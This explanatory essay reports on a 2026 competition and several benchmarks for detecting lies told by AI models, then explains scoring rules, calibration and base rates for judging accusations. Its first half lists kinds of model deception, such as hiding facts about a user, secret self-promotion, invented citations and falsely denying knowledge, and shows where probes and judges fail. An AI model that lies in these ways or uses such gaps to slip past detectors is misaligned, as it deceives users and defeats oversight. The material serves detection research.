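In the summer of 2026, researchers competed for $50,000 in prizes to build the best detector of AI lies. According to Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), the competition's web page, nine independent teams prepared the datasets, and the final ranking used the average AUROC on datasets the competitors had not seen. AUROC measures how often a detector rates lies above honest answers, and does not depend on the threshold for an accusation.

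The lies came from versions of models in three families, with 27 to 120 billion parameters. Some lies were a single false word. Others were elaborate, such as the claim that Somalia is a delicious type of pasta, and some occurred while a model was reporting on a longer task. In one of the two tracks, detectors could read the conversation, question the suspect model and consult a small model as a judge. In the other, they could also use the suspect model's activations and answer probabilities.

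EleutherAI, a research group that led both tracks for most of the competition, has published its scores on the two practice datasets, Iris and Notus. The table shows the average AUROC across the three families.

| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' judge, conversation only | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Organisers' Did-You-Lie probe | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| EleutherAI, without internals | 0.97 | 0.88 |
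| EleutherAI, with internals | 0.99 | 0.90 |

In EleutherAI's method, the judge first answers the question itself without seeing the suspect's reply. It then rewrites the reply as a list of factual claims and decides whether the reply is honest or deceptive. It decides twice, with the two options in a different order each time, because the order can bias its choice. Access to the suspect's internals added surprisingly little. On the last day, a team called SAIN Groningen overtook EleutherAI with average scores of about 0.97 with internals and 0.95 without.

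### Scores on new kinds of lie

The final datasets were a better test because competitors could not adjust their detectors to them. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examined eight of the ten and compared the 30 published entries in the track that let detectors use a model's internals. The best average score was 0.868. In the bell-curve model, that corresponds to about 79% accuracy on equal numbers of lies and honest answers. SAIN's practice score of 0.97 corresponds to about 91%. Some of the drop may be because the final datasets were harder.

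The results varied greatly with the kind of lie. For six of the datasets, the table shows the best score from any entry and the score of an ordinary probe that Al Zami and colleagues trained on statements made under honest and dishonest instructions.

| Dataset | Lies | Best entry | Ordinary probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding that the user is female | 74 of 154 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Hiding that the user is male | 75 of 155 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
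| Secret self-promotion | 34 of 182 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Invented citations | 30 of 176 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Secret concern for animals | 26 of 172 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Blood on the Clocktower | 200 of 400 | 0.61 | 0.51 |

None of the 30 entries reliably detected lies in Blood on the Clocktower, a hidden-role game like Werewolf. Al Zami and colleagues also scored randomly chosen directions in the model's activations, and about one in forty reached 0.625 or more on this dataset, so the best entry did no better than a lucky random direction.

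The winner of this track had the suspect model judge its own transcript. EleutherAI also found that this worked when Qwen 3.5 27B judged its conversations as if another model had produced them, but not with the Gemma or Nemotron models. Hopkins and colleagues similarly found that models were better at recognising lies when asked whether "the AI" had lied than when asked "Did you lie?" They suggest that a model playing a role may avoid breaking character.

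Probes carried over much less reliably. After the competition, EleutherAI tested five on a wide range of datasets, and each did very well on at least one dataset and worse than chance on another. In some cases, a probe consistently rated lies lower than honest answers. Reversing its ratings would fix this on that dataset but spoil the results on the others.

### When a lie and an honest answer are identical

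A model that replies "I don't know" is lying if it knows the answer, but the words are the same either way. To test whether judges could detect this lie, EleutherAI chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly five times out of five and 60 that it had got wrong every time, then gave every question the same apology for not knowing. Three judges from different model families still scored between 0.66 and 0.76.

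The judges seem to have used their own knowledge as a guide to what Gemma knew. One judge's ability to answer a question correctly predicted whether Gemma's denial was false, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Judges in the trivia-game studies had a similar advantage when they knew how hard the questions were. Using one's own knowledge this way should help less when the suspect knows things that the judge doesn't, and EleutherAI expects such judges to become less effective as models grow more capable.

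Liars' Bench has a similar dataset, in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. In the version for Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. A program that called every denial a lie would have a balanced accuracy of about 92% without detecting lying.

Al Zami and colleagues looked separately at 190 identically worded responses, of which 78 were lies. Their probe compared the model's activations on questions it could answer with those on questions that nobody could answer. It scored 0.79, while random directions rarely exceeded 0.73. This suggests activations contain some information about what the model knows. But the lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so the probe may have detected differences between the questions instead.

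### Public test sets and their latest scores

Liars' Bench contains 72,863 responses from four models, in seven datasets. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes some of the benchmark's other lies, such as a model insisting it is human or choosing a wrong answer when a user wants help with a weapon. In November 2026, Al Zami and colleagues reported the scores below for a detector that needs no examples labelled as lies. It combines their knowledge probe with a probe based on how a model's activations differ between playing deceptive and honest characters. The last column gives the highest hit rate among six detectors when the threshold allowed a false-alarm rate of 1%.

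| Model | Liars' Bench's own probe (AUROC) | New detector (AUROC) | Lies caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.68 | 0.91 | 47% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.53 | 0.85 | 43% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.57 | 0.80 | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 3% |

The detector improved on the older probe for three of the four models and did no better than guessing on the fourth. On the new datasets in Aletheia's Quest, the detector averaged 0.66, which would have placed it 16th out of 30. The ordinary probe averaged 0.78 and would have come fifth.

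A detector with a high AUROC can still make too few accusations to be useful. An ordinary probe scored 0.94 on Llama's denials of hazardous knowledge but caught none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold. The lies were rated higher than most honest answers, but all the ratings were too low to trigger an accusation. If 1% of answers were lies, a detector with the best hit rate in the table, 47%, would be right in about 32% of its accusations, compared with 4% in the earlier example, but it would miss more than half of the lies.

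Hopkins and colleagues released a larger dataset in August 2026, with about 200,000 examples in 12 settings. They trained Gemma models to detect some kinds of lie and then tested them on others. On the kinds used in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95, but on new kinds it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98–0.99 without special training. Those scores may be slightly too high, because GPT-5 helped to decide the labels, and two language models may apply similar criteria for what counts as a lie.

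Role-play is another weak point. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, and had people review them. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed to pick out the false statements, especially when the true and false answers came from the same character. Those probes may have learned to recognise instructions to play a dishonest part. Whether a model is lying when it stays in character is debatable, so this test is better evidence about detecting falsehoods than about detecting lies.

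Researchers disagree about whether more varied training examples would solve these problems. Hopkins and colleagues found that combining several kinds of lie in training did not help their detectors catch new kinds. Cooney and colleagues also saw no overall benefit from training the Apollo probe on more varied instructions, but they still think training on many different deceptive models is promising. By contrast, *Telling FIBS* (2026) used up to 152,980 training examples from 28 families and reports that probes can effectively detect sabotage and catch deception that a model never mentions in its reasoning.

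## Scoring accusations as probability forecasts

A judge who says "there's a 90% chance he's lying" commits to more than one who says "he's lying", because others can later check whether such claims are true about 90% of the time. Several of the AI judges in Werewolf gave probabilities like this, and people can too. Scoring rules allow such judges to be compared by giving each probability a score based on whether the accusation turned out to be true.

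### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The two best-known rules date from the early 1950s. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to devise a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". For a single accusation, the Brier score is

(*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the stated probability of a lie, and *y* is 1 if the statement was a lie and 0 if it wasn't. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to what turned out to be true. That is −log *p* for a lie and −log(1 − *p*) for an honest statement. Lower is better on both. The forecasting website Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus, another such site, uses the logarithmic one.

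Suppose an accuser is right 25% of the time, like the players in the Diplomacy test games, but states a 90% probability of a lie every time. Each correct accusation scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The mean is 0.25 × 0.01 + 0.75 × 0.81, or 0.61. The table shows how the same accusations would score at other stated probabilities, using natural logarithms.

| Stated probability | Mean Brier score | Mean logarithmic score |
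|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.61 | 1.75 |
| 99% | 0.74 | 3.46 |
| 100% | 0.75 | infinite |

Because 25% of the accusations are correct, assigning each one a probability of 25% gives the best score. An accuser who says 90% every time scores far worse than one who says 50%.

This is no accident of the example. Suppose an accuser believes that the chance of a lie is *q* but states *p*. The Brier score they should expect is

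*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term on the right depends only on *q*, so the accuser can't change it. The second term is the penalty for misstating the belief, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Saying "90%" instead of "25%" adds 0.65², or about 0.42, which raises the expected score from 0.19 to 0.61. Statisticians call a rule strictly proper if honesty is the only way to get the best expected score. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper.

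Other reasonable-looking formulas don't reward accusers for stating the probability they believe. If the penalty were the unsquared distance between the stated probability and the truth, accusers would do better to overstate their certainty. One who believed "25%" would expect a penalty of 0.375 for saying so but only 0.25 for saying "0%", and one who believed "70%" would do best to say "100%".

The two proper rules differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. If two accusers are both right 90% of the time, but one always says "99%" and the other always says "70%", the first gets a better Brier score (0.10 against 0.13, where lower is better) because 99% is closer to 90% than 70% is. The second gets a better logarithmic score (0.44 against 0.47) because that rule heavily penalizes the first accuser's rare mistakes. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters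 differently even with unlimited data, so the choice has to depend on the purpose. The logarithmic score seems the better choice if people will treat "99%" as proof.

### Calibration and discrimination

A single score doesn't show what a judge is doing wrong. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives the standard way of splitting it:

score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

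To calculate these for the Brier score, one first groups the statements by the probability the judge gave them. Calibration error, which statisticians call "reliability", is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and its share of lies. Discrimination, or "resolution", is the average squared gap between each group's share of lies and the overall share. Uncertainty is *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is now the base rate, and the judge has no influence on it.

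The judge in the earlier example hears 20 lies and 80 truths, catches 18 of the lies and wrongly accuses 24 honest speakers. Suppose this judge puts the probability of a lie at 90% for everyone they accuse and 10% for everyone else. The table compares these forecasts with two alternatives.

| Judge | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says "90%" or "10%" | 0.096 | 0.038 | 0.16 | 0.218 |
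| Always says "20%" | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.160 |
| Same accusations, but says "43%" or "3%" | 0 | 0.038 | 0.16 | 0.122 |

The judge catches 90% of lies, yet scores worse than someone who ignores the speakers and always states the base rate, only because the probabilities the judge attaches to the verdicts are wrong. Restating "90%" as "43%" and "10%" as "3%" would nearly halve the score without changing a single accusation. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor discrimination, because anyone with a record of the judge's past results can correct the stated probabilities, but that correction can't make the judge better at telling lies from truths.

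Strangers judging a video distinguish lies from truths so poorly that even well-calibrated forecasts would barely improve on saying 50% every time. If half of the statements are lies, a judge with the average rates found by Bond and DePaulo should put the probability of lying at 55% for the people they accuse and 46% for the rest. Their Brier score would be 0.248, compared with 0.250 for always saying 50% (lower is better).

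Brier scores from different settings are not directly comparable, because uncertainty depends on how common lies are. *PredictaBoard* (2025) notes that a judge who always states the base rate *q* scores *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.25 when half of the statements are lies but only 0.0475 when 5% are. In the second setting, a lie detector with a Brier score of 0.06 would be worse than always stating the base rate. A fairer comparison is the percentage by which each judge improves on the base-rate score. This is 24% for the recalibrated judge in the table and less than 1% for the recalibrated judge of strangers on video.

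The split also needs enough statements in each group. If a program gives every statement a different probability, each group contains one statement, discrimination and uncertainty cancel out, and calibration error equals the whole score. Rounding the probabilities to the nearest 10% solves this, though with a few dozen accusations most groups will still be too small to be informative.

### Can people learn to state better probabilities?

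*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices looked at images of white blood cells and estimated the probability that each cell was cancerous. Half of the cells were. People tended to be far too certain, and almost half of their answers were 10% or less, or 90% or more. The group that later improved began with a calibration error of 0.063 and discrimination of 0.058. This implies a Brier score of about 0.255, so people who classified roughly 70% of the cells correctly scored no better than if they had answered "50%" every time.

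The researchers then showed everyone the verdicts of an AI that was right 94% of the time. One group saw cautious probabilities, well below what the AI's accuracy justified. Another saw properly calibrated probabilities, which were mostly close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw verdicts with no probabilities. Only the first group was better calibrated when working alone afterwards. Their calibration error fell to 0.041, mainly because they gave fewer extreme answers.

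This suggests that people can pick up caution by example. But the participants were judging cells, so nobody was trying to mislead them, and they were tested straight after the practice. The paper also cites earlier findings that neither telling people whether they were right nor paying them by a proper scoring rule improves their calibration. Such a rule gives people a reason to report their beliefs honestly, but those beliefs may still be too extreme.

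### Do people know when they are right about a lie?

Confidence is useful only if it tends to be higher when the judge is right. DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues (1997), in *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception*, combined 18 independent samples and found an average correlation between confidence and accuracy of .04, which was not reliably different from zero. Judges were more confident when they called a statement honest, whether or not it was. They were also more confident about statements that were true, possibly because they call true statements honest more often than they do false ones.

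Earlier researchers had correlated each judge's average confidence with that judge's share of correct decisions. In *Confidence Can Be Used to Discriminate Between Accurate and Inaccurate Lie Decisions* (2019), Smith and Leach argue that this was the wrong test, because it shows whether confident people are better judges but not whether a judge's confident decisions are more often correct than the same judge's hesitant ones.

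Suppose every judge feels sure about half of the speakers and is right about 60% of them, but is unsure about the other half and is right about only 48%. Apart from luck, all the judges then have the same average confidence and the same 54% accuracy, so comparing judges would not show that confidence is related to accuracy. Anyone who had to act on an accusation would still benefit from knowing how sure the judge was, because each judge is right more often when sure.

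Correlating confidence with accuracy decision by decision doesn't fully solve the problem. *Child Witness Expressions of Certainty Are Informative*, a paper on eyewitnesses, explains that the correlation can vary widely even when confidence matches accuracy perfectly, because it depends on how often people use each level of confidence. A perfectly calibrated judge who says "50%" half of the time and "60%" the other half would produce a correlation of only .10, while one who splits evenly between "50%" and "100%" would produce .58. It is better to group decisions by confidence and calculate what share of each group was right. When Smith and Leach did this for decisions that someone was lying, the confident ones were more accurate.

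Volz, Reinhard and Müller (2022) disagreed in *The confidence-accuracy relation*. They reanalysed 12 lie-detection studies with 2,817 participants, using the various measures earlier researchers had used, and found no relationship between confidence and accuracy in any study on any measure.

The two results are easier to reconcile after estimating how strongly confidence should be related to accuracy. Smith and Leach's argument assumes the bell-curve model, in which a judge feels surest about the speakers who give the strongest impression of lying. If half of the speakers are lying and the judge is as accurate as people usually are with strangers on video, about 55% of accusations will be correct. For the tenth of speakers who seem most suspicious, the model predicts 59%. A difference of four points is hard to detect and of little use. For a judge who is right 70% of the time, as in the best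 trivia-game interviews, the same calculation gives 88% for the most suspicious tenth. Smith and Leach are probably right in principle, but confidence is a poor guide to accuracy when judges have little evidence.

People's opinion of their own ability is no guide to their accuracy either. *High confidence, low accuracy* (2026) compared 221 adults aged 18 to 36 with 109 aged 55 to 91. Both groups performed near chance and overestimated how well they had done. The older group was more confident about individual judgements but no more accurate.

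Most of these studies asked for a verdict and then a confidence rating. *Uncertain veracity judgments* (Zloteanu, 2023) instead asked for the probability that the speaker was lying. Its 210 participants watched 20 half-minute videos of strangers describing a holiday, half of whom were lying. They gave liars an average of 45% and honest speakers 38%. Asking "how sure are you" instead of "how likely is it" made no clear difference.

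When Zloteanu turned the percentages into verdicts, people caught 40% of the lies and cleared 60% of the truths, which is no better than guessing, partly because an answer of exactly 50% counted as an error. Converting percentages to verdicts also loses information. Someone who gives a liar a 45% chance of lying and an honest speaker a 30% chance has told them apart, but both answers become "honest". The study had only 20 speakers, so the seven-point gap may not hold for others, but it's a good reason to collect probabilities.

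### Base rates and a possibly corrupt source

A good probability also has to account for what was likely before anyone spoke. *Deception in evidential reasoning* (Pilditch, Fries and Lagnado, 2019) tested this with 180 people and an imaginary police investigation. There was a 10% chance that a suspect was the mob's hitman, and two inspectors would each report whether he was. Honest inspectors were right 95% of the time, but there was a 10% chance that both worked for the mob, in which case they knew the truth and always lied.

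Suppose both inspectors report that the suspect is not the hitman. Honest inspectors would both say this about 81% of the time, because he probably isn't. Corrupt inspectors would say it only if he were the hitman, which has a 10% chance. Honest inspectors are about eight times as likely to make this report, so the probability that the inspectors are corrupt should fall from 10% to about 1%. If both report that he is the hitman, that probability should rise from 10% to about 52%, because honest inspectors would rarely say so.

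People's estimates of corruption rose in both cases, although they should have fallen in one and risen more in the other. Participants also had to say whether the probability had increased, decreased or stayed the same. Only 10% answered correctly after the unsurprising report and 28% after the surprising one, while random guessing would have given 33%.

Pilditch and colleagues call this base-rate neglect. The participants could repeat the 10% figures correctly, but they seem not to have asked how surprising the report would be from an honest source. The same mistake is easy to make with any accusation. A burglar may say "I was at home all evening", but so would nearly everyone else, so the statement is hardly evidence of burglary.

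In a third version, the inspectors contradicted each other. Under the rules of the scenario, this proved them honest, because corrupt inspectors would both have told the same lie. Participants still gave an average probability of 25% that the inspectors were corrupt. This error is more forgivable, because real conspirators might disagree on purpose, and participants may not have believed that corrupt inspectors would lie every time.

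People did better when they could compare the inspectors' reports with other evidence. After a forensic expert gave an independent opinion that supported or contradicted the inspectors, between 56% and 77% of participants in each group correctly said whether the probability of corruption had risen or fallen, though their numerical estimates were often still well off. Independent evidence therefore adds information and also makes the problem easier to think about.

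Telling people the base rate of lies doesn't ensure that they use it. Street and Richardson (2015), in *Lies, Damn Lies, and Expectations*, told people that 20%, 50% or 80% of the speakers they were about to see would be truthful. These expectations influenced moment-by-moment judgements early in each statement, but later every group leaned towards belief. In their final verdicts, people who expected mostly truths showed a truth bias, but people who expected mostly lies showed no bias towards disbelief. At least for people who expect lies, this result goes against Street's own prediction that people rely on their expectations when cues are weak.

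### Moving a judge to a place with fewer lies

Perfectly calibrated probabilities become miscalibrated when the base rate changes. Suppose a judge has practised on recordings, half of them lies, and 80% of the speakers are lying when the judge says "80%". In an office where 5% of statements are lies, the judge should say about 17% on the same evidence.

The correction uses Bayes' rule:

new odds = stated odds × (odds of a lie in the new place / odds of a lie in the old place)

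A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The odds of a lie were 1 to 1 in the recordings and are 1 to 19 in the office, so the new odds are 4 to 19, which is a probability of 4/23, or about 17%. The table gives the corrected figures for other cases.

| What the judge says where 50% are lies | Where 20% are lies | Where 5% are lies | Where 1% are lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 80% | 50% | 17% | 4% |
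| 95% | 83% | 50% | 16% |
| 99% | 96% | 84% | 50% |

Most lie-detection programs learn from data in which about half of the statements are lies, so their stated probabilities need this correction in almost any other setting. Estimates by people who have trained on such recordings need it too.

The formula holds only if liars and honest people behave the same way in both places.

It also requires the new base rate, which is often a guess. If the share of lies could be anywhere from 2% to 10%, the judge's "80%" could mean anything from 8% to 31%. It's then better for the judge to report the likelihood ratio, here 4, and let others combine it with their own estimate of how common lies are.

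### Accusations that nobody checks

A score can include only the accusations that are eventually confirmed or refuted, and those may not be typical. Suppose someone makes 100 accusations and half of them are right. Investigators settle 60% of the right ones, because lies often leave evidence, but only 20% of the wrong ones, because innocence is hard to prove. That leaves 30 confirmed lies and 10 cleared speakers, so the accuser appears to be right 75% of the time.

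In odds, the distortion works like a likelihood ratio:

apparent odds = true odds × (share of right accusations settled / share of wrong accusations settled)

Here the second factor is 60%/20%, or 3, which turns even odds into 3 to 1. The distortion can also make an accuser look less accurate. If most innocent people can produce an alibi and most guilty people never confess, the two percentages might be reversed, and the same accuser would seem to be right only 25% of the time.

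Scoring only the settled cases also rewards the wrong forecasts. An accuser who honestly says "50%" about all 100 accusations gets a Brier score of 0.25 on the 40 settled ones, while a rival who says "75%" gets a better score of 0.19. On all 100, the honest accuser still scores 0.25, but the rival scores 0.31. An organisation that promotes people based on their settled cases would, over time, teach them to exaggerate.

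If investigators don't know how the settled cases differ from the open ones, they can't estimate the accuser's precision closely. With 30 confirmed lies, 10 cleared speakers and 60 open cases, it could be anywhere from 30% to 90%. They can narrow this range by picking some open cases at random and investigating each until it is settled, however much work that takes. Suppose 20 of the 60 open accusations are right. A random sample of 30 would contain about 10 lies, which suggests 20 in all 60, and adding the 30 already confirmed gives the correct total of 50. Choosing the most promising open cases instead would bias the estimate again.

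Random checks of people nobody accused are just as important. Without them, nobody can tell how many lies the accuser missed, so the hit rate can't be calculated.

### Accusations that stand or fall together

Accusations made within one conversation are rarely separate tests, although most ways of assessing a track record assume they are. A suspect who lies about being at home will also have to lie about what he watched on television and when he went to bed. A judge who realizes the story is false gets several accusations right at once, and one who wrongly distrusts an honest person will probably get several wrong.

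When accusations in the same conversation tend to be right or wrong together, a judge's record looks more informative than it is. Suppose a judge makes 100 accusations, ten in each of ten conversations, and half are right. If the accusations were independent, the margin of error on that 50% would be about 10 percentage points either way. A standard adjustment divides the number of accusations by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number per conversation and *r* is the correlation between accusations in the same conversation. With a correlation of 0.5, the 100 accusations carry only as much information as about 18 independent ones, and the margin grows to about 23 points. With a correlation of 1, they carry only as much as ten. It's usually better to collect a few accusations about each of many speakers than many about a few speakers.

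The same problem affects anyone who combines several suspicions about one speaker. Suppose 5% of speakers are lying and three accusations each have a likelihood ratio of 3. If the accusations are independent, their combined ratio is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and the probability of a lie rises to 59%. If two of the accusers are just repeating the first, the ratio is still 3 and the probability is only 14%. A single listener can make the same mistake by deciding early that a speaker is dishonest and then treating each later answer as further proof.

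When the number of guilty people is known, the probabilities behind accusations can be checked for consistency before anyone knows who is guilty. If exactly one of two clerks took the money, a detective can't reasonably be 80% sure that each of them did it. In a ten-player Mafia game with two mafia members, the probabilities that a bystander gives to the other nine players should add up to 200%, so a bystander who is 80% sure about each of four players has made a mistake.

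### How sure should an accuser be?

The probability at which to accuse someone depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Let *F* be the cost of a false accusation and *M* the cost of missing a lie, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the probability of a lie is *p*, accusing has an average cost of (1 − *p*)*F* and staying silent has an average cost of *pM*. Accusing is the cheaper choice when

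*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a false accusation and a missed lie are equally bad, the threshold for accusing is 50%. If a false accusation is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%. If an "accusation" only means opening a suitcase, and opening one needlessly is a tenth as bad as letting a smuggler through, the threshold is 9%. A group that has to eliminate somebody, as in Werewolf, needs no threshold and should choose the most likely culprit.

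The same rule requires the evidence for an accusation to have a likelihood ratio greater than *F*/*M* multiplied by the number of truths per lie. If 5% of statements are lies and a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed lie, the required ratio is 9 × 19, or 171. The strict polygraph threshold in the National Research Council's example had a ratio of 51, and the judgments of strangers watching a video have a ratio of about 1.2.

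In practice, it is usually possible to check before accusing. Suppose a false accusation counts as a loss of 90, a missed lie as a loss of 10, and a check that reliably settles the matter as a loss of 1. Without the check, it is best to accuse only when the probability of a lie is above 90%. With it, the best policy is to do nothing below 10%, check between 10% and about 99%, and accuse without checking only above that. An accuser who is right 25% of the time is then quite useful, provided everyone treats the accusations as reasons to check.

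Overstated probabilities do harm by leading people to act on accusations they should ignore. Suppose a false accusation is four times as bad as a missed lie, so a listener should act only when the probability of lying is above 80%. An accuser says "90%" about each of 100 people, of whom 25 are lying. Acting on all 100 accusations would do as much harm as 300 missed lies (75 × 4), while ignoring them would mean 25 missed lies. If the accuser had said "25%", the listener would have ignored them.

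Scoring rules measure this kind of damage. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) describes a result from earlier work that links them to thresholds. For a person whose threshold is *t*, the result assigns a loss of *t* to a false accusation and 1 − *t* to a missed lie, because that ratio makes *t* the right threshold. A proper score for a stated probability is then a weighted total of the losses from acting on it, taken across all possible thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score gives extra weight to those near 0% and 100%, which is why it so heavily penalizes an accuser who says "99%" and is wrong.

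An organisation that knows how much it loses from each kind of mistake can skip the general scores and add up the losses it would have had from following each judge's advice. The general scores are more useful when different people will use the same probabilities for different purposes, for example when one office decides whom to interview and another decides whom to dismiss.

### Believing that someone lied and accusing them

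A person can think that someone is probably lying and still have good reason to say nothing, because accusing has downsides that believing doesn't. Experiments that record only verdicts don't separate how likely people think a lie is from how willing they are to make an accusation.

In the study by von Schenk and colleagues, the judges who accused only 19% of the authors may have been protecting the authors' bonuses. A judge who cared only about the £0.50 for a correct verdict should have accused whenever a lie seemed more likely than not. But if an accusation would lose an honest author £2, and the judge minded this as much as losing £2 personally, a false accusation would in effect cost the judge £2.50 and a missed lie £0.50. The judge should then accuse only if the chance of a lie was above 83%, and would be right to answer "honest" if it was 60%.

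Von Schenk and colleagues considered asking judges for probabilities instead, but decided against it because the payments would have been hard to explain, it was unclear how a probability should affect the author's pay, and people in ordinary life usually either accuse someone or don't. These are good reasons for a study of accusations, but without probabilities we can't tell from the 19% how many authors the judges disbelieved.

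People resisted the most confident accusations of an 89%-accurate AI, although Loconte and colleagues had predicted that they would follow it more closely when its confidence was high. The researchers suggest that the social penalty for calling someone a liar may help explain this resistance. Asking people separately what they believed and what they would be willing to say could test this explanation.

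An accusation of lying is also a claim about what the speaker believed, not just about whether the statement is false. Suppose an investigator is 90% sure that a witness gave the wrong time, and thinks that 70% of witnesses who get such things wrong do so on purpose. The chance that this witness lied is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. Scoring the "90%" against the railway's records measures the investigator's skill at spotting errors, not lies. To score accusations of lying, the judge and the scorer must agree beforehand that the question is whether the speaker believed the statement, and must agree on what evidence will settle it.

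Proper scoring rules encourage honesty only if the score is all the judge cares about. An officer who knows that an estimate of 80% or more will lead to an arrest may say "85%" to secure one or "75%" to prevent one, and a slightly worse Brier score won't deter the officer. One remedy is to have judges record their probabilities before they learn the threshold, and to let someone else decide what to do.
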